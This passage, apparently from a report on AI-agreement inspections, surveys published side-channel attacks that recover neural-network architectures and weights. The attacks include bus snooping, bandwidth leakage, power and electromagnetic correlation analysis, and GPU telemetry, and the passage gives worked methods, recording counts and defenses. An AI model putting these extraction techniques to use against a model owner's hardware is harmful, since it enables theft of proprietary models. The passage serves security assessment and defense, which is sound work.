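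In *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, Weerasena and Mishra (2023) tried to reduce the number of candidates. They targeted accelerators in which an internal buffer feeds an array of small processing elements, and neighbouring elements pass values to each other. When a kernel slides by one pixel, the array already holds most of the values it needs and fetches only the new ones. In one of their examples, with a 2×2 kernel and four processing elements, the second cycle needs only one new input value. The number of new reads depends on the layer's dimensions, so it gives the attacker another constraint besides the volumes.

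Weerasena and Mishra's method recovered the structures of LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2 (an object detector). They tested it on generic versions of two common designs and had to assume typical settings for pooling layers. The method relies on reads at a finer level than the traffic to main memory, so the observer needs deeper access to the chip. They note that someone in the supply chain could insert a Trojan during design or manufacture.

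### Traffic on a GPU's memory bus

Hu, Liang and colleagues explain in *DeepSniffer* why GPUs are harder targets than custom accelerators. The software turns each layer into one or more small GPU programs, which it chooses while the network runs. A convolution can become more than ten programs, and NVIDIA's library has seven ways to compute a convolution. The GPU also keeps recently used data in an internal cache, so part of the traffic never reaches the bus.

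Hu and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. The first uses electromagnetic signals to estimate how long each program runs and how much data it reads and writes. These estimates are enough to recover only networks whose layers form a simple chain. The second taps the GPU's memory bus and the PCIe link, which connects the GPU to the computer's main processor. This attacker also gets the memory addresses, which make it possible to recover networks with branches. Neither attacker reads the data itself, so encrypting it does not stop them.

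An earlier version of the work, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), details the method. For each GPU program, the attacker records six features, including its duration, its read and write volumes, and how far back in the sequence its input was produced. Using these features alone, the attacker mislabelled about 30% of programs. Batch normalisation and ReLU, for instance, produce similar bus traffic.

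Speech recognition has a similar difficulty, since a single sound may be ambiguous while the sentence around it is not. Hu and colleagues borrowed a standard speech-recognition method, a recurrent network that predicts the whole sequence of layers from the whole sequence of programs. They generated 8,500 random networks and trained it on 80% of them. They then tested it on well-known designs, using the same normalised edit distance as Maia and colleagues:

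| Network | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.017 |
| VGG-16 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.068 |
| Inception | 0.117 |
| NASNet-large | 0.132 |

Inception and NASNet are deeper and have more complicated branches, but the errors were still mostly minor. In ResNet-34, the method inserted a few extra ReLUs but got all the convolutions right.

The addresses also reveal how branches connect, which the magnetic sensor and the Edge TPU attack could not determine. If a layer reads a block that an earlier layer wrote, the two are connected. This works well for the layers where branches meet, because the data they need has usually left the cache and the GPU has to fetch it over the bus again. When a network added two branches together, more than 98% of its reads went to external memory.

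To estimate dimensions, Hu and colleagues started with the ReLU layers, which read nearly all their input over the bus and write the same amount back, so their traffic gives their size. That size is also the output size of the layer before and the input size of the layer after. The estimates of input and output size were up to 98% accurate for most layer types, but less accurate for fully connected layers, which are often small enough for the cache to hide part of the traffic.

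Hu and colleagues ran the networks on an NVIDIA K40 and, instead of attaching a probe to the bus, used NVIDIA's profiling tool nvprof to produce the record that a bus tap would have captured. A real tap would give a noisier record. When they added random errors of 30% to the traffic volumes, the edit distance on their validation networks rose from 0.08 to 0.16, so the method tolerates some noise.

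They also measured how much the recovered architecture helped attackers who altered images to fool the victim network. These attacks succeeded 14.6 to 25.5% of the time without any knowledge of the architecture and 75.9% of the time with the extracted architecture.

### Reading the link between processor and GPU

In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recovered an entire network, including its weights, by inserting a commercial protocol analyser between the processor and the GPU of a working machine. The link was unencrypted, so the analyser recorded the actual data. In their scenario, a company sells its network to customers inside a locked-down computer, which the customers own and can therefore open.

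The recording is hard to interpret because NVIDIA does not document the commands that cross the link. On one GPU, running a small digit-recognition network on a single image produced more than a million packets, about 2% of which were useful. Packets also arrived out of order, so Zhu and colleagues sorted them, then worked out the format of two kinds of command, one that moves data to the GPU and one that launches a program there.

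The launch command contains the address of the program, and the program itself had crossed the link earlier. Zhu and colleagues identified each layer by looking up its program in a database that matches programs to layer types, which they had built by running known networks. The launch command also contains settings such as the stride, along with the addresses of the program's inputs and outputs, which show how the layers connect. To find the weights, they followed the addresses back to the command that first moved the data to the GPU. For the largest blocks, that command omitted the size, so they calculated it by multiplying the kernel's width, its height and the two channel counts, as in the worked example.

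The attack was tested on three networks running on three GPUs, a GT 730, a GTX 1080 Ti and an RTX 2080 Ti. The largest network was a version of VGG-16 with 15 million weights and biases. Reconstruction took between 5 and 17 minutes and needed only one image. The copies had exactly the same accuracy as the originals on 10,000 test images. They lacked only the dropout layers, which are active only during training.

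Reading the weights off the link goes beyond a side channel in the strict sense, since the attacker sees the secret directly. Encrypting the link would hide the weights but not the size and timing of the transfers. The analyser has to be in place when the machine loads the weights, since later traffic refers to them only by address.

### When only the amount of traffic is visible

Confidential-computing servers encrypt data in memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. A stricter design also hides the memory addresses. In *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators*, Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021) assumed both protections and studied how much an attacker could learn from bandwidth alone, meaning how much data crosses the memory interface at each moment.

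Bandwidth varies because an accelerator has too little internal memory for a whole layer's weights. The software cuts the weights into tiles and the chip loads them one at a time, so each layer produces a series of bursts of reads. The size and spacing of the bursts depend on the layer's dimensions. Banerjee and colleagues ran an open accelerator design, VTA, on an FPGA at 100 MHz and added a counter for the bytes read from memory. They sampled the counter 250,000 times per second, or once every 400 clock cycles.

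For AlexNet, VGG-11 and VGG-16, the method found every layer boundary and reported no false ones. For the ResNets, which have many short layers, it also found every boundary but reported many that did not exist. Only a third of the boundaries it reported for ResNet-50 were real. Given the correct boundaries, a classifier identified 95.3% of the layers, compared with 82.6% from running time alone. The attacker first has to record every plausible layer and tile size on the same kind of accelerator.

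Their remedy was to make the traffic constant. The accelerator splits every transfer into pieces of equal size and sends them at equal intervals. If the network has nothing to load, the accelerator sends fake requests. The table shows precision, the share of reported boundaries that were real:

| Network | Real boundaries | Precision with normal traffic | Precision with constant traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
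| AlexNet | 4 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| VGG-11 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| VGG-16 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| ResNet-18 | 23 | 0.64 | below 0.0001 |
| ResNet-34 | 36 | 0.72 | below 0.0001 |
| ResNet-50 | 52 | 0.33 | below 0.0001 |

At a precision of 0.03, an attacker looking for AlexNet's four boundaries would have about 130 candidates. The defense slowed execution by 14.6% on average and 19.3% at worst, with traffic fixed at 200 megabytes per second. A higher rate would slow the network less but waste more bandwidth on fake requests. Constant traffic still reveals how long the network runs. The defense changes only the memory interface, and Banerjee and colleagues did not measure whether it also made the chip's power draw flatter.

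### Would an inspector have this access?

An inspector with a power meter on a rack would have none of the access these attacks need. The meter records the rack's total power, not memory addresses or byte counts. That total includes the energy used to move data but doesn't show it separately, so the inspector wouldn't have the data volumes that make the worked example solvable.

A host could easily refuse to let an inspector tap a memory bus or a PCIe link, and would probably notice an attempt. Newer hardware also makes the memory bus harder to tap. The K40 that Hu and colleagues studied has its memory chips on the circuit board, while the largest data-centre GPUs now have theirs inside the same package as the processor, with no exposed memory bus to probe.

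The bandwidth attack needs less access than the others. Banerjee and colleagues note that cloud operators already collect memory-traffic statistics for each customer to balance loads and guarantee service. They also describe an attacker who shares the accelerator, reads memory constantly and notices when the victim's traffic slows those reads, though they did not test this. Their own attack relied on a counter, and a host could include similar counters in the telemetry it gives an inspector. Such telemetry could reveal layer boundaries at 250,000 readings per second but would usually miss them at ten. An agreement that lets inspectors read memory counters would therefore need to limit how often they read them.

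## Can the trained weights be recovered as well?

An attacker who recovers a network's weights as well as its architecture can run the model without the expense of training it. Batina and colleagues recovered weights from slow microcontrollers, and Zhu and colleagues copied them off an unencrypted link, but neither opportunity exists when a GPU runs a model from its own memory. The attacker then has to infer each weight from tiny differences in the chip's power draw or magnetic field. The usual method is correlation power analysis (CPA), in which the attacker makes many guesses at a secret value, predicts the power draw for each, and keeps the guess whose prediction best matches many recordings.

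### Testing guesses against recordings

A chip can't compute a layer's weighted sum in one operation. It multiplies an input by a weight, adds the product to a running total, stores the total and moves on to the next input:

z(i+1) = w(i) · x(i) + z(i), starting from z(0) = 0

Here w(i) is a weight, x(i) is the input it multiplies, and z(i) is the total so far. If the attacker knows the input and the total so far, only the weight is unknown. A weight can take only a limited number of values, so the attacker can try them all.

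Turning a guess into a prediction about power requires a leakage model. The Hamming weight model assumes that power rises with the number of ones in a value's binary form, so 11 (1011 in binary) counts as three. The Hamming distance model assumes that power rises with the number of bits that change when a new value replaces an old one. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) associates the first with values travelling along a bus and the second with values replacing one another in a register, the chip's smallest and fastest storage.

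Suppose the total so far is 5 and the secret weight is a whole number from 1 to 5. The attacker feeds in the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and records power readings of 12, 14, 17, 13 and 14. Under the guess that the weight is 2, an input of 3 takes the total from 5 to 5 + 2 × 3 = 11. In binary, that is a change from 0101 to 1011, and three digits differ. The attacker repeats this for every guess and every input:

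| Guess | New totals | Predicted digit changes | Correlation with the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2, 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 8, 11, 14, 17, 20 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 | 2, 1, 2, 1, 3 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 4, 2, 2, 3, 4 | −0.67 |

Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The readings follow the predictions for 2 most closely, so 2 ranks first. The attacker doesn't have to know how much power one digit uses or how much the rest of the chip draws, because a constant offset or scale doesn't change the correlation. After recovering the weight, the attacker calculates the next total and starts on the next weight.

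If the total had started at zero, the guesses 1, 2 and 4 would have tied, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at its end, so x, 2x and 4x contain the same number of ones. The first weight in each sum is therefore the most ambiguous.

### One weight on a microcontroller

Trained weights are usually not whole numbers, and computers store them in floating-point form. This is scientific notation in base two, with a sign, an exponent and a string of digits called the fraction. Doubling a floating-point number changes only its exponent, so the ambiguity remains.

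*Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a single 32-bit weight, 1.43, in the first layer of a very small network on a microcontroller. Because a 32-bit number has about four billion possible patterns, the attack started with a coarse search of 40,001 values between −2 and 2 and kept the six best. These were close to 1.43, −1.43, and 1.43 divided by 2, 4, 8 and 16. A finer search around each of the six identified the right one, and a final comparison using all 32 bits gave the exact value.

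The attack succeeded in 99 of 100 trials with 171 recordings, and in every trial with 263 or more. But Fillo and colleagues had first made 50,000 recordings with known weights to learn how the chip's power varied with the result of the multiplication. They made these on the same board they later attacked, so they did not have to account for differences between devices. The chip also ran at only 7.37 MHz and did each multiplication in many small steps. A GPU runs at over a hundred times that speed and performs many multiplications at once.

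### BarraCUDA: thousands of weights from a small GPU

A GPU runs hundreds of threads (parallel streams of work) at once, and the other threads add noise for an attacker who wants one thread's total. The timing also shifts from run to run. Horvath and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025) dealt with both problems on the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, two small NVIDIA boards for robots and cameras.

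They first had to find out how the GPU adds up the products, because an attacker who assumes the wrong order will predict the wrong totals. NVIDIA's inference software is proprietary, so they disassembled the compiled program. On the Jetson Nano, each instruction performs two multiplications and adds each result to a separate running total. The GPU combines the two totals only at the end, so an attack that assumed a single total would have failed.

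They then had to find when each weight leaked. They recorded the network on their own device many times with one weight fixed and many times with that weight chosen at random. A statistical test compared the two sets of recordings at every instant. The chip was handling that weight whenever the two sets differed clearly. Noise and shifting clocks made the recordings hard to line up, so the researchers aligned each stretch separately before running CPA on it.

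The target was EfficientNet-B0, an image network with millions of weights. On the Jetson Nano, the weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the team considered only values between −5 and 5, which left about 35,000 candidates for each. They recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers. The number of recordings needed varied a lot from weight to weight, but 20 million were always enough.

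Recording took ten days and alignment another day or two. The same aligned recordings can be used for every weight, but the computation takes about six minutes per weight. At that rate, a million weights would take more than eleven years, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines. Horvath and colleagues judged that extracting the full model was beyond their own resources but not those of a well-funded company or state.

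An attack on the Jetson Orin Nano recovered 316 weights, all from the first layer. Each weight was an 8-bit integer with only 256 possible values, and recovering one took about 300,000 recordings on average. Recovering weights from deeper layers was much harder because the chip's instruction multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds all four products to the total at once. The stored result then depends on four weights, which have about 4.3 billion possible combinations.

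An attacker who controls the inputs can set three of every four to zero, leaving one weight to guess. Horvath and colleagues showed that this works on a separate network with a single fully connected layer. In the deeper layers of a real network, the attacker would have to find images that happen to produce zeros in the right places, and the researchers did not test this.

The experiment also used randomly chosen weights instead of trained ones, which turned out to matter even though the attack doesn't depend on what a weight means.

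### Kraken: using more of each recording

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked Tensor Cores, the specialised matrix units that newer GPUs use for most neural network arithmetic. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network on a Jetson Orin Nano.

They got more out of each recording in two ways. BarraCUDA had predicted the power of a single thread. But GPU threads work in groups of 32, and in this network each group multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs at the same moment. The new attack predicted the digit changes in all 16 totals together:

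predicted power = Σ HD(old total, new total), summed over the 16 totals

HD is the Hamming distance. Adding up the 16 totals turns what BarraCUDA had treated as noise into signal.

The other improvement came from kernel reuse. As a convolution slides its kernel across the image, the chip uses the same weight at several moments in one recording. Horvath and colleagues combined two or three of these moments, and for one weight the correct guess ranked first after only 10,000 recordings.

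For the group-level method alone, the Kraken paper gives an average of 100,000 recordings per weight in one sentence and 300,000 in another, and contrasts this with the millions that BarraCUDA needed. That comparison holds for the Jetson Nano, but on the Orin Nano, which both attacks used, BarraCUDA averaged about 300,000. Using the lower Kraken figure, the average improved about threefold, although Kraken faced a faster clock and units that do more at once. Kraken still relied on setting three of every four inputs to zero.

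### A language model from a metre away

In the same paper, Horvath and colleagues tried to recover weights from Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model from Meta, running on a consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090. With the antenna 100 centimetres away behind glass, they targeted one weight from each of the query, key and value matrices that an attention layer applies to its input. They averaged 500 recordings for each of 4,000 different inputs, or two million recordings in all.

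The hardware adds eight products together before it stores a result. Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights and had to find only the last, which left 5,106 candidates. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. These ranks are far better than chance, so the antenna does pick up information about the weights. But the attack found the exact weight in only one of three attempts, even with the other seven known.

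Without that help, the attacker would also have to guess the combined contribution of the other seven weights, which makes about 20 trillion combinations for each weight. That contribution would have to stay constant across recordings, which is difficult because a language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a fixed list of numbers before the first attention layer. The attacker can choose the tokens but not the numbers, and so can't set inputs to zero. Horvath and colleagues describe the attack's practical use as limited.

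Other information was much easier to get. Generating a token takes one forward pass, and the passes were distinct enough in the signal for an observer to count the tokens. The first pass always took longer than the rest, and larger batches took visibly longer, though not in proportion to their size. Someone with an antenna could therefore learn how busy a machine was and roughly how it was handling requests without recovering any weights.

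Models adapted from public ones may be a realistic target for weight theft. Many developers adapt a public model with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. An attacker who recognised the public model would need to recover only the additional weights.

### What happens when the attacker wants the whole network

Horvath, Batina and Yarom, who worked on both attacks, also co-wrote *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* with Qaiss and others to test whether the method can scale. They simulated an attacker who sees exactly how many digits change in each total, without any noise. The attacker had to work through a trained network from front to back using its own earlier guesses, including any mistakes. Most earlier attacks had stopped near the input or assumed that the attacker knew the preceding weights.

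They measured how many recordings the attacker needed for a copy that classified images as accurately as the original. For comparison, they ran the same kind of attack on AES, the standard cipher for protecting data:

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES cipher | 1 | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
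| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have about the same number of weights, so the number of layers seems to matter more than the number of weights. In VGG-11, the second layer took 500 recordings, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the requirement grows exponentially with depth. The evidence is weak because they tested only three networks and never completed the deepest. The doubling can't have continued through all of VGG-11, because 20,000 recordings were enough for the whole network. Still, the deeper layers were clearly harder to recover, and the researchers had two explanations.

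Deeper layers receive less varied data, which makes their weights harder to recover with CPA. CPA relies on how the power changes as the inputs change. If an input is zero in every recording, every guess at its weight predicts the same total, so the attacker learns nothing about that weight. Values inside a cipher stay varied because the cipher scrambles its data thoroughly, but a classifier discards differences between photographs as it reduces thousands of them to a few categories.

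This is why random weights make a poor test. When Qaiss and colleagues gave their small network random weights between −5 and 5, as in the BarraCUDA experiment, the values it computed grew past the largest a 16-bit number can hold. With the small starting weights that standard software assigns before training, the values shrank towards zero. In both cases, the deeper layers processed nearly the same values in every recording, and by the fifth convolutional layer the attack got every weight wrong. With trained weights, the attack worked in much deeper layers, especially when the inputs were real photographs rather than random pixels.

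They also found a partial remedy. Since a kernel is applied at many positions in an image, the attacker can choose the position where the inputs vary most. With 40,000 recordings, the attack produced a working copy of VGG-11 only with this choice.

Rounding can make different guesses for a weight look identical. A 16-bit floating-point number has only about three significant decimal digits. Suppose a computer keeps exactly three, and the attacker is comparing the guesses 0.123 and 0.124 for a weight whose input is 1. If the running total is zero, the new totals are 0.123 and 0.124. If the running total is 45.0, both new totals round to 45.1, so no measurement of the total can separate the two guesses.

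The running total tends to grow as the chip adds more products, so later weights in a sum are the hardest to recover. For the first weight, about a quarter of inputs gave the same result for the correct value and its nearest neighbour. This share rose to about half for the second weight and nearly all for the last weights in long sums. Even with 150,000 perfect recordings, the attacker could not recover every weight of the eight-layer network exactly.

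The signs of the weights were also hard to recover. If all the inputs to a sum are positive or zero, reversing the sign of every weight reverses the sign of every total but barely affects the pattern of digit changes. In the last layer of the small network, such a reversal made the copy consistently misclassify one category. A few labelled images were enough to detect the error and correct the signs.

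### A working copy is cheaper than an exact one

Most attackers would not need to recover every weight exactly. After 5,000 recordings, the copy of the small network matched the original's accuracy of 84.45%, although some of its weights were wrong. Altered images that fooled the copy also fooled the original about as often as images made with an exact replica would have.

Rounding hides a weight's last digits, but it also means that getting them wrong often has little effect. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running totals returned to their original values within a few additions. ReLU removes other errors because it turns every negative number into zero, correct or not. By contrast, a single wrong bit in a cipher's key makes the decrypted message useless.

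An attacker who recovers only the early layers' weights can still keep them and train the remaining layers. Qaiss and colleagues found that this took fewer labelled images than training from scratch.

Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, took a different approach to copying that avoids guessing weights. A ReLU neuron is off when its weighted sum is negative and on when the sum is positive. They used the magnetic signal only to tell whether two inputs left a neuron in the same state. Starting from one input that turned the neuron on and one that turned it off, they repeatedly halved the distance between the two until they found a point where the sum was very close to zero.

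Each point where a neuron's sum is zero gives an equation for its weights. Suppose a neuron has two inputs and a bias b, and its sum is zero at (2, 0) and at (0, 3). Then 2w₁ + b = 0 and 3w₂ + b = 0, so w₁ and w₂ are in the ratio 3 to 2. Their absolute size remains unknown, but the attacker can compensate for it in the next layer. The attacker then only has to work out the sign.

On a microcontroller, Coqueret and colleagues copied a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters. The copy gave the same answer as the original for 93.2% of inputs. A copy of a shortened version of MobileNetV1, an image network for phones, matched its original for 88.4%. Both are complete networks, far larger than anything CPA has extracted from a GPU. But the attacker must be able to choose inputs freely and read the state of individual neurons, which is much easier on a processor that handles neurons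 one at a time. The approach has not yet been tested on a GPU.

### Adding realistic noise

The recording counts in the table assume perfect measurements. Qaiss and colleagues then added random noise, measured in the same units as the digit changes, to the small network's recordings. With a typical error of 4 digits, a working copy took about 200,000 recordings instead of 5,000. At 8 digits it took about 400,000, and at 16 digits even 800,000 were not enough.

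To find out how noisy a real GPU is, they simulated the BarraCUDA experiment and raised the noise until the success rate matched that of the physical attack, which happened at about 850 digits. A 16-bit total can change by at most 16 digits, so the noise in one recording is more than fifty times the largest possible signal. Averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of recordings, so attackers need millions of them.

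At that noise level, the simulated attacker used 12.24 million recordings to recover 86% of the first layer's weights under BarraCUDA's conditions, where the weights were random and the attacker was given the correct earlier values at each step. When the attacker faced a trained EfficientNet-B0 with realistic photographs and had to rely on its own earlier guesses, it recovered 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.74% in the second.

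The result isn't conclusive, because it rests on the noise in one experiment on one board, and the Kraken attack has since made better use of each recording. The simulation also covers only 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. Qaiss and colleagues note that networks using integers may be easier to attack, since integer addition doesn't round, but they leave the question open. But better measurements alone would not have made the attack on ResNet-18 succeed, because it failed even without noise.

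### Weights as an inspection risk

Today's leading models are much larger, with billions to trillions of weights according to Horvath and colleagues. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights in 96 layers, and Google's PaLM has 540 billion in 118. Each layer contains several weight matrices. At the BarraCUDA rate of six minutes per weight, GPT-3 would take about two million years of computing, or two years on a million machines. More machines would not solve the problem of depth, because the attacker would still lack the information needed to tell one guess from another. Qaiss and colleagues spent more than $5,000 on computing in a failed attempt on ResNet-18, which has only 21 layers.

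An inspector checking a training run would face a further obstacle, because CPA combines many recordings on the assumption that the weight is the same in all of them, and training changes the weights at every step. Late in training the changes are small, so an inspector who wanted only approximate values might still combine recordings from neighbouring steps, but no one has demonstrated this. The inspector would also need to know the training data being processed at each moment. A finished model serving customers is an easier target because its weights stay fixed for weeks or months.

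A power meter on a rack is far too slow for recovering weights. In the BarraCUDA experiments, the leakage appeared only at five billion readings per second or more, with a probe beside the chip. A meter taking ten readings per second would take one for every 92 million cycles of a GPU running at 920 MHz, and each cycle can update many totals. Averaging over that many updates would hide the individual digit changes that CPA depends on.

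Radio equipment needs separate treatment. The far-field test on the RTX 4090 took only four million readings per second because its receiver, like the one Xiao and colleagues used, removed the fast carrier wave first. A rule that limited only how fast power meters take readings would therefore not cover an antenna. A host worried about its weights would have more reason to object to a receiver in the server hall, or a probe inside a machine, than to a meter on the power supply.

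## Do the attacks work on transformers and data-centre GPUs?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted image networks on microcontrollers, small accelerators or consumer graphics cards. A site covered by an AI agreement would mostly run transformers, the networks behind language models, on much larger data-centre GPUs. Few teams have tested the attacks on transformers running on these GPUs, and none has done so at the scale of the leading models.

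### Repeated blocks

A transformer represents each token as a fixed-length list of numbers. The length, called the embedding dimension, is 512 in some small models and runs into the thousands in large ones. The lists pass through a stack of identically designed blocks, each containing an attention layer and a feed-forward network. The attention layer has several heads, each of which can learn a different kind of relationship between tokens, while the feed-forward network processes each token separately. Someone copying the design would need at least the number of blocks, the number of heads, the embedding dimension and the width of the feed-forward network.

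The first transformers, which Google researchers built for translation in 2017, had two stacks of blocks. The encoder reads the whole input at once. The decoder then writes the output one token at a time. Most current language models have only a decoder, which processes the prompt in one long pass and then makes a short pass for each new token.

Because every block does nearly the same work, a trace should contain the same pattern once per block. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trace from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, running Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers held a magnetic probe under the circuit board, directly below the processor, while the model generated a token. The trace shows the embedding lookup, then 16 similar stretches, one for each block, and then the multiplication that scores every entry in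 the vocabulary. The blocks are easy to count, but the Raspberry Pi is very slow. The final multiplication alone took 22.5 milliseconds, long enough for the oscilloscope to take more than 11 million readings.

Xiao and colleagues got similar information from GPUs. They trained their classifier on 2,560 architectures, including transformers, and tested it on 260 others that used only layer types from the training set. Across five consumer GPUs, it identified the layer type correctly for 97.6% of readings and estimated 94.0% of the layers' settings correctly. For variants of BERT, an early language model, the normalised edit distance averaged 0.093, or about one error for every eleven steps. Xiao and colleagues also recorded Llama and could make out its attention and feed-forward layers, but they present large language models as a possible extension, not a result.

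They averaged their receiver's readings down to 10,000 per second before classifying them. Most telemetry is far slower than that.

### Energon: seven readings per second

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) uses only the power and temperature readings that NVIDIA's monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, gives to any user, even one without administrator rights. The attacker rents part of a cloud GPU while the victim's model runs on another part of the same chip. The sensors measure the whole chip, so the attacker's readings include the power and heat from the victim's model.

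Chaudhuri and colleagues began with a laptop GPU and a small translation model with one encoder block and one decoder block. Power rose to about 6 watts while the encoder ran, then climbed in steps to about 20 watts as the decoder wrote its output. They attribute the steps to the decoder processing more text with each word it adds. A convolutional network drew a steady 27.5 watts. Larger transformers drew more power and produced more steps.

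If each step corresponds to one generated word, the number of steps should depend on the length of the output, not on the number of blocks. A larger model may take longer to generate each word, so a slow sensor detects more of the steps. In any case, the steps are not individual layers like those visible in the Raspberry Pi trace.

The main experiments used an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU. Chaudhuri and colleagues measured its power and temperature seven times per second for 120 seconds per recording. They made 100 recordings per model and let the GPU cool to 28°C before each one. They trained a small convolutional network on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

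They built nine transformers of their own, with 6 to 48 layers and 8 to 32 attention heads. The classifier first picked the number of heads, which it got right every time. A further classifier then picked the number of layers from those that occurred with that number of heads:

| Attention heads | Layer counts to choose from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6, 12 | 100% |
| 12 | 12 | No choice to make |
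| 16 | 12, 24, 32, 48 | 96.25% |
| 32 | 24, 32 | 100% |

With 20 test recordings per model, 96.25% works out at three mistakes in 80.

The classifier was then tested on eight published language models from four families (four sizes of T5, two translation models from Meta, one from Google and one from the MarianMT project). It identified the right family 89% of the time on average and 95% at best. Always guessing T5 would have scored 50%, since half the models were T5s. The classifier always identified the number of attention heads within the T5 family and the number of layers within Meta's pair. On eight published vision transformers, which process images, it identified the right family 84.75% of the time on average.

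On a shared GPU, other customers' jobs also affect the readings. When Chaudhuri and colleagues ran a matrix multiplication alongside the victim's model, the average accuracy of identifying the model's family stayed at about 89%. The accuracy of identifying the specific model within a family fell from 100% to 92% for Meta's models and 87% for T5. Adding a third and fourth process made little further difference. These background jobs were heavy and fairly steady, and a job whose load varied unpredictably would probably interfere more.

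Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested whether the recovered details were useful by building substitute models. Their copy of a MarianMT translation model had the right number of layers and heads, but they had to guess the width of its feed-forward network. The copy's translations scored about 93.5 out of 100 for similarity in meaning. The score barely changed when they raised the guessed width from 512 to 1,024 or 2,048, so a high score is weak evidence that the copy's design matched the original's. They also built substitutes for two vision transformers and used them to alter images. On average, about 94% of the altered images fooled the original models.

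### What choosing from a list can show

Researchers call this kind of test closed-set classification, because the classifier picks an answer from a fixed list of candidates it already knows. The length of the list limits how much the attacker can learn:

information ≤ log₂(number of candidates)

Choosing among nine candidates yields at most log₂(9), or about 3.2 bits of information, and choosing among four families yields at most 2 bits. Kurian and colleagues' attack on the Edge TPU chose among 5,528 possible settings for each layer, yielding up to 12.4 bits per layer and about 350 bits for a 28-layer network.

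Chaudhuri and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on different recordings of the same models. Inferring the layer count of an unseen model would be much harder. If that model could have anything from 1 to 100 layers, its layer count would provide up to 6.6 bits of information, and the attacker would need a rule relating power to layers that also held for layer counts between those in the training data. Energon did not test for such a rule, for example by leaving the 24-layer models out of training and checking whether the classifier could estimate their layer count.

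Chaudhuri and colleagues defend their approach on the grounds that the most downloaded transformers share a small set of layer and head counts. That is reasonable when an attacker suspects that a company is running a public model, but much less so when the model is a developer's own unreleased design, which is what a host under inspection would want to hide.

A closed-set classifier also assigns every input to one of its known classes, even when none is correct. Alhalawani and colleagues showed this using a classifier that recognised 50 medical and other sensitive words from a Raspberry Pi's emissions. It labelled medical words outside its list as one of the 50, often with high confidence. Likewise, Energon's classifier would assign a 40-layer model to one of its nine configurations.

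The perfect scores for attention heads are also puzzling, because adding heads to a standard transformer divides the same embedding dimension into smaller pieces and hardly changes the amount of arithmetic. The classifier may have distinguished the models by overall size instead. Among the T5 models, the number of heads rises with size from 8 to 32, so size alone would be enough to determine the number of heads. Seven readings per second would also be more likely to capture size than internal structure, since each reading covers about seven complete forward passes if a model generates 50 tokens per second.

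Knowing a model's size is still useful to an observer, but power draw is an imperfect guide to size because power draw also depends on batch size. A small model running a large batch could draw about as much power as a larger model running a small one.

The largest published language models in the test had about three billion parameters, less than 2% of GPT-3's total. All eight also had an encoder and a decoder, so the clear contrast between the encoder and decoder phases on the laptop GPU would take a different form in a decoder-only model.

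### NVIDIA's reply, and other attacks on shared chips

Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publication. NVIDIA replied that operators should disable telemetry for more security-sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides one GPU into separate partitions for different customers. It added that it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose.

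The advice leaves the decision to whoever runs the machine. More than a year later, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an A100, another data-centre GPU, with MIG switched on. A program without administrator rights, confined to one small partition, could still read the whole chip's power draw.

Switching off telemetry would not close every channel between partitions. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies the GH200, a module that combines an NVIDIA processor and GPU. When the GPU reads a region of the processor's memory often enough, the hardware alerts the driver, which moves that region to the GPU's own memory. All the partitions share one driver, so a customer can time these moves and detect when another customer's work slows them down. An attacker could use the delays to distinguish running programs, including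 language models, with roughly 90% accuracy, and to estimate how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6.

NVIDIA did not consider this a security issue. It called the leakage coarse-grained and noted that customers who do not trust each other do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues respond that their attack does not need a shared NVLink. The results do fit the description "coarse-grained", since the attack again picks from a list of known programs.

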